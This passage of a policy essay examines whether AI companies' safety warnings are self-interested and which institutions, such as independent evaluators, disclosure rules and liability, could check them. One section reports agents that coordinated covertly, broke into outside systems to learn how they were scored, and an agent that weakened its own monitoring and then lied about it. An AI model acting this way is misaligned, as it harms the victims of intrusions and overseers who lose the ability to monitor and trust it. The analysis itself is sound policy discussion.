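Regulators in other countries reached similar conclusions. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) fined Apple another €98.6 million that December, finding that Apple could have given users the same protection with a single request. In Germany, the head of the competition authority also said that Apple may go beyond the legal minimum, according to iClarified's *Apple Agrees to Rework App Tracking Transparency Prompts in Germany* (2026). Apple agreed in August 2026 to make the pop-up's wording and design neutral and keep them so for seven years. Reuters' *Apple to change app data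 consent rules, German regulator says* reports that Apple still thinks the original was clear and effective, and that Apple says Germany's privacy authorities agree.

Apple has appealed the French decision, and as of April 2026 the court had not ruled on the merits, according to *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*. These decisions also rest on Apple's dominance over iPhone apps, and no AI company has that kind of control over its market. But comparing how a company treats itself with how it treats others would be useful in AI. If Anthropic's filters blocked security questions from another company's tool but let the same questions through from its own, we would have good reason to suspect the filters, even if hacking is a real danger.

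### Which warnings did the 2026 break-ins support?

Between July and September 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. These incidents are better evidence than any company's warnings, because they had real victims and outsiders have looked into some of them.

OpenAI let the evaluator METR investigate the attack on Hugging Face. In August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring their test.

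This supports Jack Clark's warning from October 2025 well. Like the boat-racing agent in his essay, the agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued a high score at the expense of what their developers intended, but they could do far more damage than a boat in a video game. Clark was right about this part of his warning, although he had a commercial interest in it.

The incidents also support the warning that AI agents can break into real systems, and show that developers can't reliably contain these agents. Anthropic's four cases resulted from a setup mistake, in which it told its models that they were in a simulation although they were connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real. Until then, its warnings about other companies' carelessness had been easier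 to believe than its reassurances about itself.

Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models, as CNN and *The Indian Express* reported. Meta had been arguing against strict rules and had no reason to make AI look dangerous, so it is hard to explain all of these incidents as marketing by companies that want regulation. OpenAI's disclosure also hurt the company, since California sued it over the attack in November.

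We should be careful about comparing companies by the number of incidents they publish. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. A company that published none might have safer agents, might not have looked for misbehavior, or might have kept quiet about what it found.

Several larger warnings remain untested. Amodei wrote in September that a more capable swarm of agents might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, and that period isn't over. The agents in these incidents pursued narrow goals, and people stopped them. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. OpenAI did report in October that one of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring and then falsely denied it, which is some evidence for warnings about deception. But that falls far short of an AI permanently escaping human control. The incidents also provide no evidence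 about biological weapons.

The break-ins don't support every rule the companies have asked for. The agents ran on closed American models inside the companies' own test systems, so the break-ins aren't an argument for restricting open-weight models or keeping chips out of China. They aren't a strong argument for testing models before release either, the rule Amodei and Hassabis have pushed hardest, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A law that applied only when a company was ready to sell its model would have come too late. Legislators who take these incidents seriously should also ask for rules about how companies contain the models they are still testing.

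## Do self-interested warnings make people disbelieve real ones?

There is little evidence that people who decide AI companies warn for profit stop listening to anyone who warns about AI. If they do, the quarrel between David Sacks and Jack Clark could do harm whichever of them was right. Experiments show that people often, but not always, discount a speaker who has something to gain. Hardly any research has tested whether they then ignore other people's warnings about the same danger. In 2026, most Americans worried about AI even though few trusted the companies that make it.

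### Distrust, disbelief and inaction

A self-interested warning could make people distrust the speaker, disbelieve in the danger, or oppose action against it. Suppose a paint company warns that a rival's solvent causes cancer and asks for a ban. One customer decides the company is greedy but stops using the solvent anyway. Another concludes the solvent is harmless, because the company had a reason to invent the danger. A third believes the warning but opposes the ban because it would reward the company. All three would say no if a pollster asked only whether they trusted the company.

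Nick Rowley, the lawyer in the suit over the alleged slowdown agreement, is a bit like the third customer, because he fears AI but opposes how the companies are dealing with it.

### Speakers who say what we expect

In 1978 the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested how people respond to a warning from somebody with a known bias. Participants read about a town whose main employer had to change how it disposed of its waste. A quick change might ruin the company, and a slow one might pollute the river permanently. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the quick change. The researchers told some participants that he had been linked to environmental groups and others that he had been linked to industry. In some versions he spoke to company workers, and in others to environmentalists and people who depended on tourism.

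*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) reports that when a candidate's speech matched his environmentalist past, participants thought he was sincere but saw the facts through his own bias. When it matched the views of an environmentalist audience, they thought he was telling the audience what it wanted to hear. Both impressions made him less persuasive than a candidate whose speech went against his past or his audience's views.

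A company can't make its warnings fully persuasive just by proving it believes them. A listener may accept that Dario Amodei has worried about AI since before he founded Anthropic and still think the worry biases how he reads the evidence.

But the experiment compared a predictable speaker with a surprising one, so it doesn't show that a predictable warning is worse than no warning. Wood also cites a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano in which a speaker who took the expected side lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker people knew nothing about. In some other experiments, the expected effect didn't appear.

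People may also forget who warned them. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave readers articles attributed to trusted or distrusted sources. The trusted sources changed more minds at first, but after four weeks the difference had disappeared. One explanation is that readers remembered the claim longer than their suspicion of its source. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect, and later experiments found it only under some conditions.

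### Doctors and drug company trials

The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* describes the best-known experiment on financial interests, which Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published in 2012. The researchers gave 269 American specialists in internal medicine summaries of three trials of made-up drugs. The trials had strong, middling or weak methods, and each summary named a drug company as the funder, named the government's National Institutes of Health, or named no funder. The doctors could tell good methods from bad ones, but they trusted industry-funded trials less than other trials with equally good methods, even when those methods were rigorous.

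Two European experiments found no clear effect. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) tested psychiatrists, and *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) tested general practitioners.

| Study | Doctors | What each doctor read | Effect of naming an industry funder |
|---|---|---|---|
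| Kesselheim and colleagues | 269 in the US | Three summaries of invented trials | The odds of being willing to prescribe were about half those for an NIH trial |
| Tijdink and colleagues | 395 in the Netherlands | One summary of an invented trial | Credibility of 4.64 out of 10, against 4.76 with no funder named |
| Buffel du Vaure and colleagues | 354 in France | One summary of a real trial, with the names changed | Confidence 0.2 points higher out of 10, or 0.4 lower if the summary also listed the authors' financial ties; neither statistically significant |

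The French study was too small to reliably detect a modest effect. The European doctors also didn't know that the study was about funding, whereas the Americans did, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). Each European doctor read only one summary, so they couldn't compare funders.

When the researchers later asked the Dutch psychiatrists whether a drug company can influence a study's results, their average agreement was 8.0 out of 10. But they hadn't applied this belief to the summary they read. People may therefore discount a self-interested source mainly when something reminds them of the interest. If so, AI companies should expect more skepticism than drug companies, because critics of AI companies constantly mention the motive.

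Discounting a self-interested source can be reasonable. The journal's editor thought doctors should judge a trial by the quality of the full report. The physician who wrote the *NEJM* post sided with the sceptics, because a company can make choices that don't show even in a full report, such as leaving out a side effect. Cochrane's evidence on sponsorship bias supports him. As the Bayesian example showed, a self-interested warning should count for less than a disinterested one. Discounting does harm only when people overdo it or also discount sources with nothing to gain. The American doctors didn't discount such sources, since they trusted the NIH trials most.

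These experiments are also an imperfect guide to warnings. The industry trials mostly gave doctors evidence that a drug worked, which is more like an AI company's claim that its model is safe than a warning.

### Does crying wolf cost lives?

Weather forecasters have long worried that people will ignore a real warning after too many false ones. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado deaths and injuries across the United States from 1986 to 2004 with the share of recent local warnings that were false alarms. It estimated that a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more where that share was one standard deviation higher.

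This study is impressive because it measures casualties instead of opinions. But it statistically compares different places, and Simmons and Sutter couldn't observe whether the victims had heard a warning and ignored it.

Survey results are less consistent. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found that a county's false-alarm rate didn't predict whether they took shelter. Another survey found that it did, although people in counties with more false alarms didn't think their warnings were less accurate. Dow and Cutter (1998) studied coastal South Carolina, where officials called for evacuations before two hurricanes in 1996 that came ashore in North Carolina instead. The first false alarm had little influence on whether people evacuated before the second hurricane.

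Reducing false alarms can also mean missing more real dangers. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons explains that forecasters have become more reluctant to issue warnings, so they miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. He still sees merit in cutting false alarms. Someone who tells AI researchers to stop raising false alarms is asking for the same trade, and should say how many missed dangers they would accept.

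None of these studies involved a warning from a company that stood to profit from it, such as one that sells storm shelters. People may forgive a forecaster's honest mistake more easily than a false alarm that made somebody money.

### Why AI warnings are harder to score

A tornado warning covers a specific place and usually lasts less than an hour. If no tornado comes, everybody can count the warning as a false alarm. Many AI warnings have no such time limit. For example, no number of quiet years would disprove a claim that AI might one day escape human control.

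Other warnings are premature. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 looked silly when the full model came out and little happened, but the danger it feared came with later models, which could write convincing fakes cheaply.

Even a warning with a number attached is hard to test. Suppose one expert says that the chance of an AI disaster is 10% a year and another says it is 1%, and you think they are equally likely to be right. Three years pass without a disaster. The chance of that was 73% if the first expert is right (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and 97% if the second is. Your confidence in the first expert should therefore fall from 50% to

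0.73 / (0.73 + 0.97) ≈ 43%

Three quiet years are weak evidence that the first expert cried wolf, though many people would say so by then. Because the evidence is weak, people who warn insincerely can also continue for years without being caught.

A warning can also prevent the disaster that would have proved it right. Companies fixed flaws that Mythos had found, and if no wave of attacks follows, some people will say that Anthropic exaggerated.

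Amodei's September 2026 warning about a swarm of AI agents is better than most because it gives a date. If nothing like what he described has happened by September 2027, his critics can fairly hold that against him, though he said only that it could happen.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics worry about the opposite, that people will believe the companies' most dramatic warnings and forget about harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how likely or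 serious various outcomes were.

The headlines about catastrophe raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce participants' concern about present harms, and in the first experiment, concern about AI's ability to cause such harms rose slightly. Participants thought present harms more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read.

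The second experiment gave the critics some support. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third, larger experiment didn't reproduce this result. Overall, the study is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't reduce people's other worries in the next few minutes.

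Sarah Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, told the Associated Press that Silicon Valley is more comfortable discussing unproven threats than data centres' environmental impact, mass surveillance or AI in war. Her complaint is mostly about what companies and governments discuss, rather than what individuals worry about. A Senate committee that spends its only AI hearing of the month on extinction can't use it to discuss surveillance, even if voters worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, makes the same distinction. It concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

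The evidence for Shoker's complaint is mixed. Most of the AI laws that US states had passed by the end of 2025 were about deepfakes or disclosure, so two years of talk about extinction hadn't stopped legislators from dealing with present harms. The companies' proposals fit her complaint better. Anthropic's framework and the Hassabis plan both concentrate on catastrophic dangers, and the Hassabis plan leaves out military use. To test her argument properly, researchers would have to count hearings, grants and investigations before and after the big warnings, and estimate what officials would have done without them.

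### Experiments that vary who warns about AI

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have told people what an AI company stood to gain from a warning and then measured whether they believed in the danger. The closest studies don't mention what the source stood to gain, don't involve an AI company, or don't assign participants at random.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans messages about AI and the environment. Those about AI's energy use raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by about 5 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them made little difference, but neither would profit from the regulation.

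Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, came closer. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each looked for 40 seconds at a mock social media post describing an AI risk. The post was attributed to one of six sources, including scientists, the government and AI companies. Zhang released the data in June without the results. The study varied the source but not what participants knew about the source's interest, so even a low score for companies could have several explanations.

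The most suggestive evidence comes from focus groups. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious asked groups of liberals and conservatives to react to scripts about AI risk (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The first script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei did, and they run the companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The second script, which replaced the three men with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, was much more persuasive. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

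We can't be sure that the change of evidence caused the difference, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script and used small discussion groups rather than a randomised experiment. But a conservative who dismisses a warning from Altman and is then alarmed by a real break-in can still believe in the danger. In the first round, people also supported the script's six safety policies, including federal testing, compulsory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

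A better experiment would give all participants the same warning but randomly credit it to an AI company, to the same company with a note about what it would gain, or to a university researcher. A week later, all participants would read a second warning from a government scientist. If those who read the note believed the scientist less than the others did, we would finally have direct evidence that self-interested warnings damage real ones.

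### What Americans thought in 2026

The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports that more than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 didn't trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI. About 70% distrusted Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Some of these people may have barely heard of Amodei, and Zuckerberg did almost as badly without issuing similar warnings, so the survey doesn't show that Amodei's warnings hurt him.

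Anthropic's survey of 51,993 Americans, described in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), found that only 15% trusted AI companies to govern what they build. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), one in five adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. University researchers, international bodies and independent journalists were among the more trusted sources.

Belief in the danger was still high. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll from the same month in which most people accepted AI leaders' warnings that AI could destroy humanity.

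Support for action on AI was also widespread. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of adults in an October AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reported that a vast majority wanted companies to be required to meet independent safety benchmarks. In Anthropic's survey, 71% wanted regulation. Anthropic had an interest in that answer, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which doesn't sell AI, found similar support. Of the 1,330 adults it surveyed in February and March, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of both parties.

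CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that distrust of companies has destroyed belief in the risk. Distrust may increase support for rules, since people who don't trust a company have more reason to want somebody to watch it. Consistent with this, *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found in a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions. According to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), the danger for executives is that voters will believe their alarming talk and demand regulation.

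But we can't tell from polls what caused these opinions. Between the spring and autumn of 2026, Americans heard more warnings from chief executives, but they also heard about AI agents breaking into other companies' computers. Many were also worried about their jobs. Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, up from 73% a year earlier. Any of these could have raised concern about AI.

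We also don't know what people would have thought if the warnings had come from somebody else. Suppose 80% of adults would have worried about human survival if no AI company had stood to gain. The companies' motives would then have persuaded 7% of adults not to worry, and Quinnipiac would still have reported 73%. When distrust and worry go together, we also don't know which came first, because someone who already fears AI has a good reason to distrust the people building it.

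Agreeing with a warning in a poll is also easier than acting on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argued that there was little strong evidence that prominent warnings, such as the 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by AI scientists and executives, had increased public interest in regulation. Any lack of effect could reflect disbelief, but people can also believe a warning and see nothing useful to do about it.

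### Why some leaders reject the warnings

The views of a few officials matter more than those of thousands of survey respondents. President Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, according to ABC News, and Sacks has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for calls to slow down. It is unclear whether the companies' motives made these men disbelieve the warnings or only gave them an argument to use.

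Trump's remark blames a foreign rival rather than companies seeking profit, so it could also apply to a warning from a scientist with nothing to sell. His policy also predates the dispute over Anthropic's motives, since he revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day in office in January 2025, nine months before Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. But Marc Andreessen had been making a version of that accusation since 2023, so it may have influenced Republicans before they took power.

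Sacks's record suggests that his view did not depend on the motive. In March 2026 he conceded that Anthropic might be sincere, but he continued to oppose its proposals. He later saw merit in the plan from Demis Hassabis, even though Hassabis's employer, Google, also stood to gain. He objected most consistently to government control, whoever proposed it.

Other interests could explain the resistance equally well. ABC News notes that AI has driven much of America's recent economic growth and that Trump has made deals tying the economy more closely to technology firms. A president who depends on that growth has a reason to reject warnings that might slow it, just as Sacks's investments gave him one.

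Warnings from people who gain nothing from them haven't fared much better. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, quit in September and called for a pause, which probably cost him money. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and has warned about AI ever since. In an essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, a Chinese scholar says an international audience nodded gravely at one of Hinton's speeches, but that governments go straight back to competing after such conferences. If company profits were the main obstacle, Hinton should have had more success.

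The administration sometimes acts as if the danger is real. It suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, reportedly because it was worried about China, and its testing centre checks models for dangerous abilities. It seems much more willing to believe in threats from foreign users than in AI that escapes control.

The companies' motives therefore probably gave disbelievers an argument more than they created the disbelief. That argument can still matter, because it gives a senator who is unsure about AI a respectable reason to vote no, much as the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to support the Sunday liquor laws. It doesn't seem to have persuaded most Republican voters, who told Annenberg that the government had done too little. But Trump can veto a bill without persuading them.

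## Which institutions make policy less dependent on companies' motives?

Officials rely on AI companies for most of what they know about frontier models. Governments can reduce that dependence by backing outside inspectors, punishing false statements, paying for independent experts and changing how they write rules. Companies can often weaken these remedies because they supply much of the access, money and staff that the remedies depend on.

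### An evaluator inside the company

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. Outsiders therefore read the material and publish their conclusions.

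*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, by the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), describes the access Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a third-party evaluator. They have office space and about as much access as Anthropic's own risk team, except to customer data, privileged legal advice and, usually, the design of the models. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand cuts only in categories fixed in advance, such as confidential intellectual property, but it decides what belongs in them. METR may say publicly whether a cut was justified and how much access it had.

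The first big test came on 5 November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Here Anthropic had a broader right to redact, which covered any non-public information. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. They took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

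In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There, it put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but also called exceeding 2 "plausible". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures. The numbers barely differ, so this was hardly a cover-up, but the public got the more reassuring part of the analysis. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

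METR has criticised Anthropic's reasoning before. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. According to 春夏冬, they accepted that the risk was low but thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much harm, not because the safeguards were good. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't change the wording of the review's conclusions.

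But METR sees only what a company agrees to show it. Bot Mutiny reports that halfway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. That figure would have helped anyone trying to judge the company's sincerity.

An evaluator that relies on companies for future access also has a reason to avoid offending them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR let any of them withdraw silently. METR admitted that its need for good relationships had affected its judgment calls, and that it had left out some unflattering claims that it considered weak and not very relevant. A member of the November team had received a job offer from Anthropic, which they declined, and a colleague without that conflict checked their work.

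The best evidence on how to keep inspectors honest comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013 by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

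Anthropic defines independence as not depending financially on the company under review. METR comes fairly close to this standard. It says it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money. Accenture, which Anthropic has also hired as an evaluator, is further from the standard because Anthropic pays it directly. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic would prefer a pooled fund or public money, and that neither exists yet. Anthropic has promised a proposal on government support for evaluators by 15 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

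Even a well-paid auditor needs something definite to audit, such as whether a factory's smoke exceeds a set limit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warned that talk of "verifying" safety commitments was premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

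### Who should judge a secrecy claim?

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its November assessment, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is both a safety reason and a commercial one. If Anthropic had found a way to train better models at half the cost, publishing it would speed up the race that Dario Amodei wants to slow and would also give away Anthropic's lead. A company would therefore make the same redaction whether it cared about safety or only about profit.

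A judge could instead ask whether each item needs to stay secret. METR could not publish details of the bottlenecks in Anthropic's research, its estimates of algorithmic progress, or some of its intermediate measurements. An account of how Anthropic got past a bottleneck would help a competitor. One overall figure for algorithmic progress would help much less, although rivals might learn from it that a large gain was possible.

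In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR checked whether Anthropic had correctly labelled five redactions as protecting intellectual property or public safety. METR can object to a redaction but can't overrule it.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the November redactions. On 4 December, White, who runs Anthropic's British office, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White called the material "highly commercially sensitive" and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

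Drug regulation offers a better arrangement. Since 2016 the European Medicines Agency has published the clinical reports behind new medicines. A company proposes redactions and gives its reasons, and the agency decides. In the first year the agency accepted only about a quarter of the redactions that companies proposed on grounds of commercial confidentiality. An AI regulator with the same power would probably accept a larger share, since training methods can be more dangerous if misused than drug trial results. But companies would at least have to justify each redaction to someone who had read the full text.

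That regulator would also become a target for spies. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. An office holding secrets from every frontier developer would be a much more tempting target, so the regulator's staff should read the most sensitive documents on the companies' premises and take no copies.

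The American and British AI testing institutes could make policy less dependent on companies' motives if legislators gave them the power. The British institute looks like the safer choice because the American one also has to promote American AI abroad.

### Disclosure of interests

Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt. For example, a witness tells a committee that she owns shares in an AI company, and the committee gives her evidence less weight. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment that shows how disclosure can go wrong. Participants saw jars of coins briefly and from a distance, then guessed how much money was in them. Advisers who had seen the jars up close gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the participant's guess was accurate, and others if it was high.

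| What the adviser earned money for | Adviser's average suggestion | Participant's average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | about $16 | about $14 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| A high guess, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure made the biased advisers exaggerate by another $4. Participants discounted the advice, but not by enough, so they still guessed higher than people who hadn't been told about the conflict of interest. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may inflate their advice to offset the discount they expect, and may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

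Similarly, an AI company that opens its testimony by admitting it would profit from a rule may feel free to exaggerate the danger. But a legislator, unlike the participants, can check the company's claims against other evidence. Disclosure also works better when it comes early enough to change behaviour. In a later experiment, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could refuse a conflict of interest did so more often if they would have to disclose it.

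Legislators should ask for more than a list of shareholdings. A company that supports a bill could state what the bill would cost it, what it would cost its three closest competitors, and which clauses it drafted. These answers would be easier to disprove than a vague admission of interest.

### Liability for misleading safety claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives its customers. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the agency confirmed it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. The FTC had opened the investigation that summer. It has not said which products or statements it is examining, and an investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

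Under the FTC's rules, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. "We care deeply about safety" is too vague to test, but "Our agents run in isolated environments" is a factual claim, and after the break-ins of 2026 a customer might want to see the evidence for it.

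In 2024 the FTC used this power against an AI safety claim, alleging that Evolv Technologies had misled schools about how well its AI-powered scanners detected weapons. Evolv settled, and some schools gained the right to cancel their contracts. States have similar laws. That same year, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which had told hospitals that its AI made severe errors less than once in 100,000 times. Texas thought the figure was probably wrong, and the company denied wrongdoing.

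California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack rests on the claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A company could lose that kind of case without having said anything false. California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

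SB 53's wording seems to cover exaggeration as well as false reassurance, but exaggeration will be much harder to punish. "Our model might escape human control" is a prediction, which the speaker can usually defend as an honest opinion. *Noerr* also protects most of what companies tell legislators from antitrust claims, and the constitutional right to petition the government makes other claims difficult. Liability therefore works best when companies falsely assure customers that their products are safe, and does little to stop them from exaggerating risks to legislators.

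Enforcement can also make companies disclose less. Brinsa reports that the FTC planned to ask METR, an AI evaluator, for information. A developer that expects a prosecutor to obtain its evaluator's files may share fewer of its own files with the evaluator. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the most important disclosures and protecting companies that promptly report their own incidents, but not companies that lie about them.

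### Public experts, independent money and conflicted committees

In their interviews, Wei and colleagues found more fear of weak rules than of rules that crush rivals. They recommended building technical expertise in government and civil society, funding AI research independently of industry, tightening ethics and transparency rules, giving civil society easier access to policymakers, and adding procedural safeguards.

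The British AI Security Institute is the best argument for governments having their own experts. Its hacking tests largely confirmed Anthropic's claims about Mythos and showed that OpenAI had caught up, and neither company would have been a credible source for both findings. But a government has to pay such experts enough to keep them, because testers who expect to work for OpenAI in two years may hesitate to embarrass it.

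Research funded by industry can be independent if industry doesn't control the research. The Health Effects Institute has studied air pollution since 1980, with about half its budget from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from carmakers. In the 1990s, industry groups attacked a Harvard study that linked fine particles to early deaths. The institute arranged a reanalysis, which confirmed the main results in 2000, even though some of the companies that funded it didn't welcome them. A similar fund for AI research could be financed by a compulsory levy on frontier developers. Its researchers would also need guaranteed access to the developers' models.

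Committees can balance their membership or require members with conflicts of interest to recuse themselves. The Hydrolevel case shows why recusal matters, and votes on new medicines help to show when it is needed. Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied 1,379 people who had voted on the US Food and Drug Administration's drug committees between 1997 and 2011. Members with no financial ties had about a 52% chance of voting for the company whose drug was under review, while members with ties only to that company had about a 63% chance. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias.

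An AI committee could bar people who own shares in a single developer from voting on that developer's products, without excluding everyone who has ever worked in the industry. A stricter rule could leave the committee without anyone who has trained a large model. A committee with three company engineers and three campaigners is balanced only if the campaigners have the time and knowledge to argue with the engineers.

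### Thresholds, expiry dates and competition review

A good threshold spares small companies, but someone has to keep it up to date. SB 53 requires a California state agency to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, although the legislature can ignore the recommendations. Companies also adapt to thresholds. French labour law becomes much stricter when a firm reaches 50 employees, and economists have found an unusual number of French firms with 49. Regulators could weaken this incentive by phasing duties in, so that a developer just over the threshold takes on only a few of them.

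An expiry date prompts legislators to reconsider a rule once they know more, which suits AI because computing thresholds become obsolete within a few years. But their review may be cursory. In 2006 Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act that were due to expire. Congress can also let a law lapse by doing nothing, as it did with the federal ban on assault weapons in 2004. If an AI law had an expiry date, companies that dislike it would only need Congress to do the same. It seems better to let only the technical details of an AI law expire, such as the threshold and the list of tests, and to keep the basic duty in force until Congress repeals it.

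Competition authorities could also review safety bills before legislators vote. They would ask who would have to pay, whether a newcomer could comply, and whether a less restrictive rule would protect people equally well, much as the French authority did with Apple's pop-up. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, set a large-scale precedent when it reviewed Greek law in four industries and, by 2013, had found 555 restrictions on competition. It recommended changing 329 of them and estimated the benefit of its own recommendations at €5.2 billion a year.

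A competition authority knows little about biological weapons, so it should not have a veto. Companies could also use its review as another chance to lobby. For example, Meta might submit studies arguing that a rule is expensive to follow, and Anthropic might submit studies arguing that it is cheap. The review would be most useful if it were short, public and finished before the vote.

### A public regulator or licensed private ones?

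In 2019 Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private companies to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. In 2025 Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version. Developers that joined a licensed private body and met its standards would gain protection from lawsuits over what their customers did with their models.

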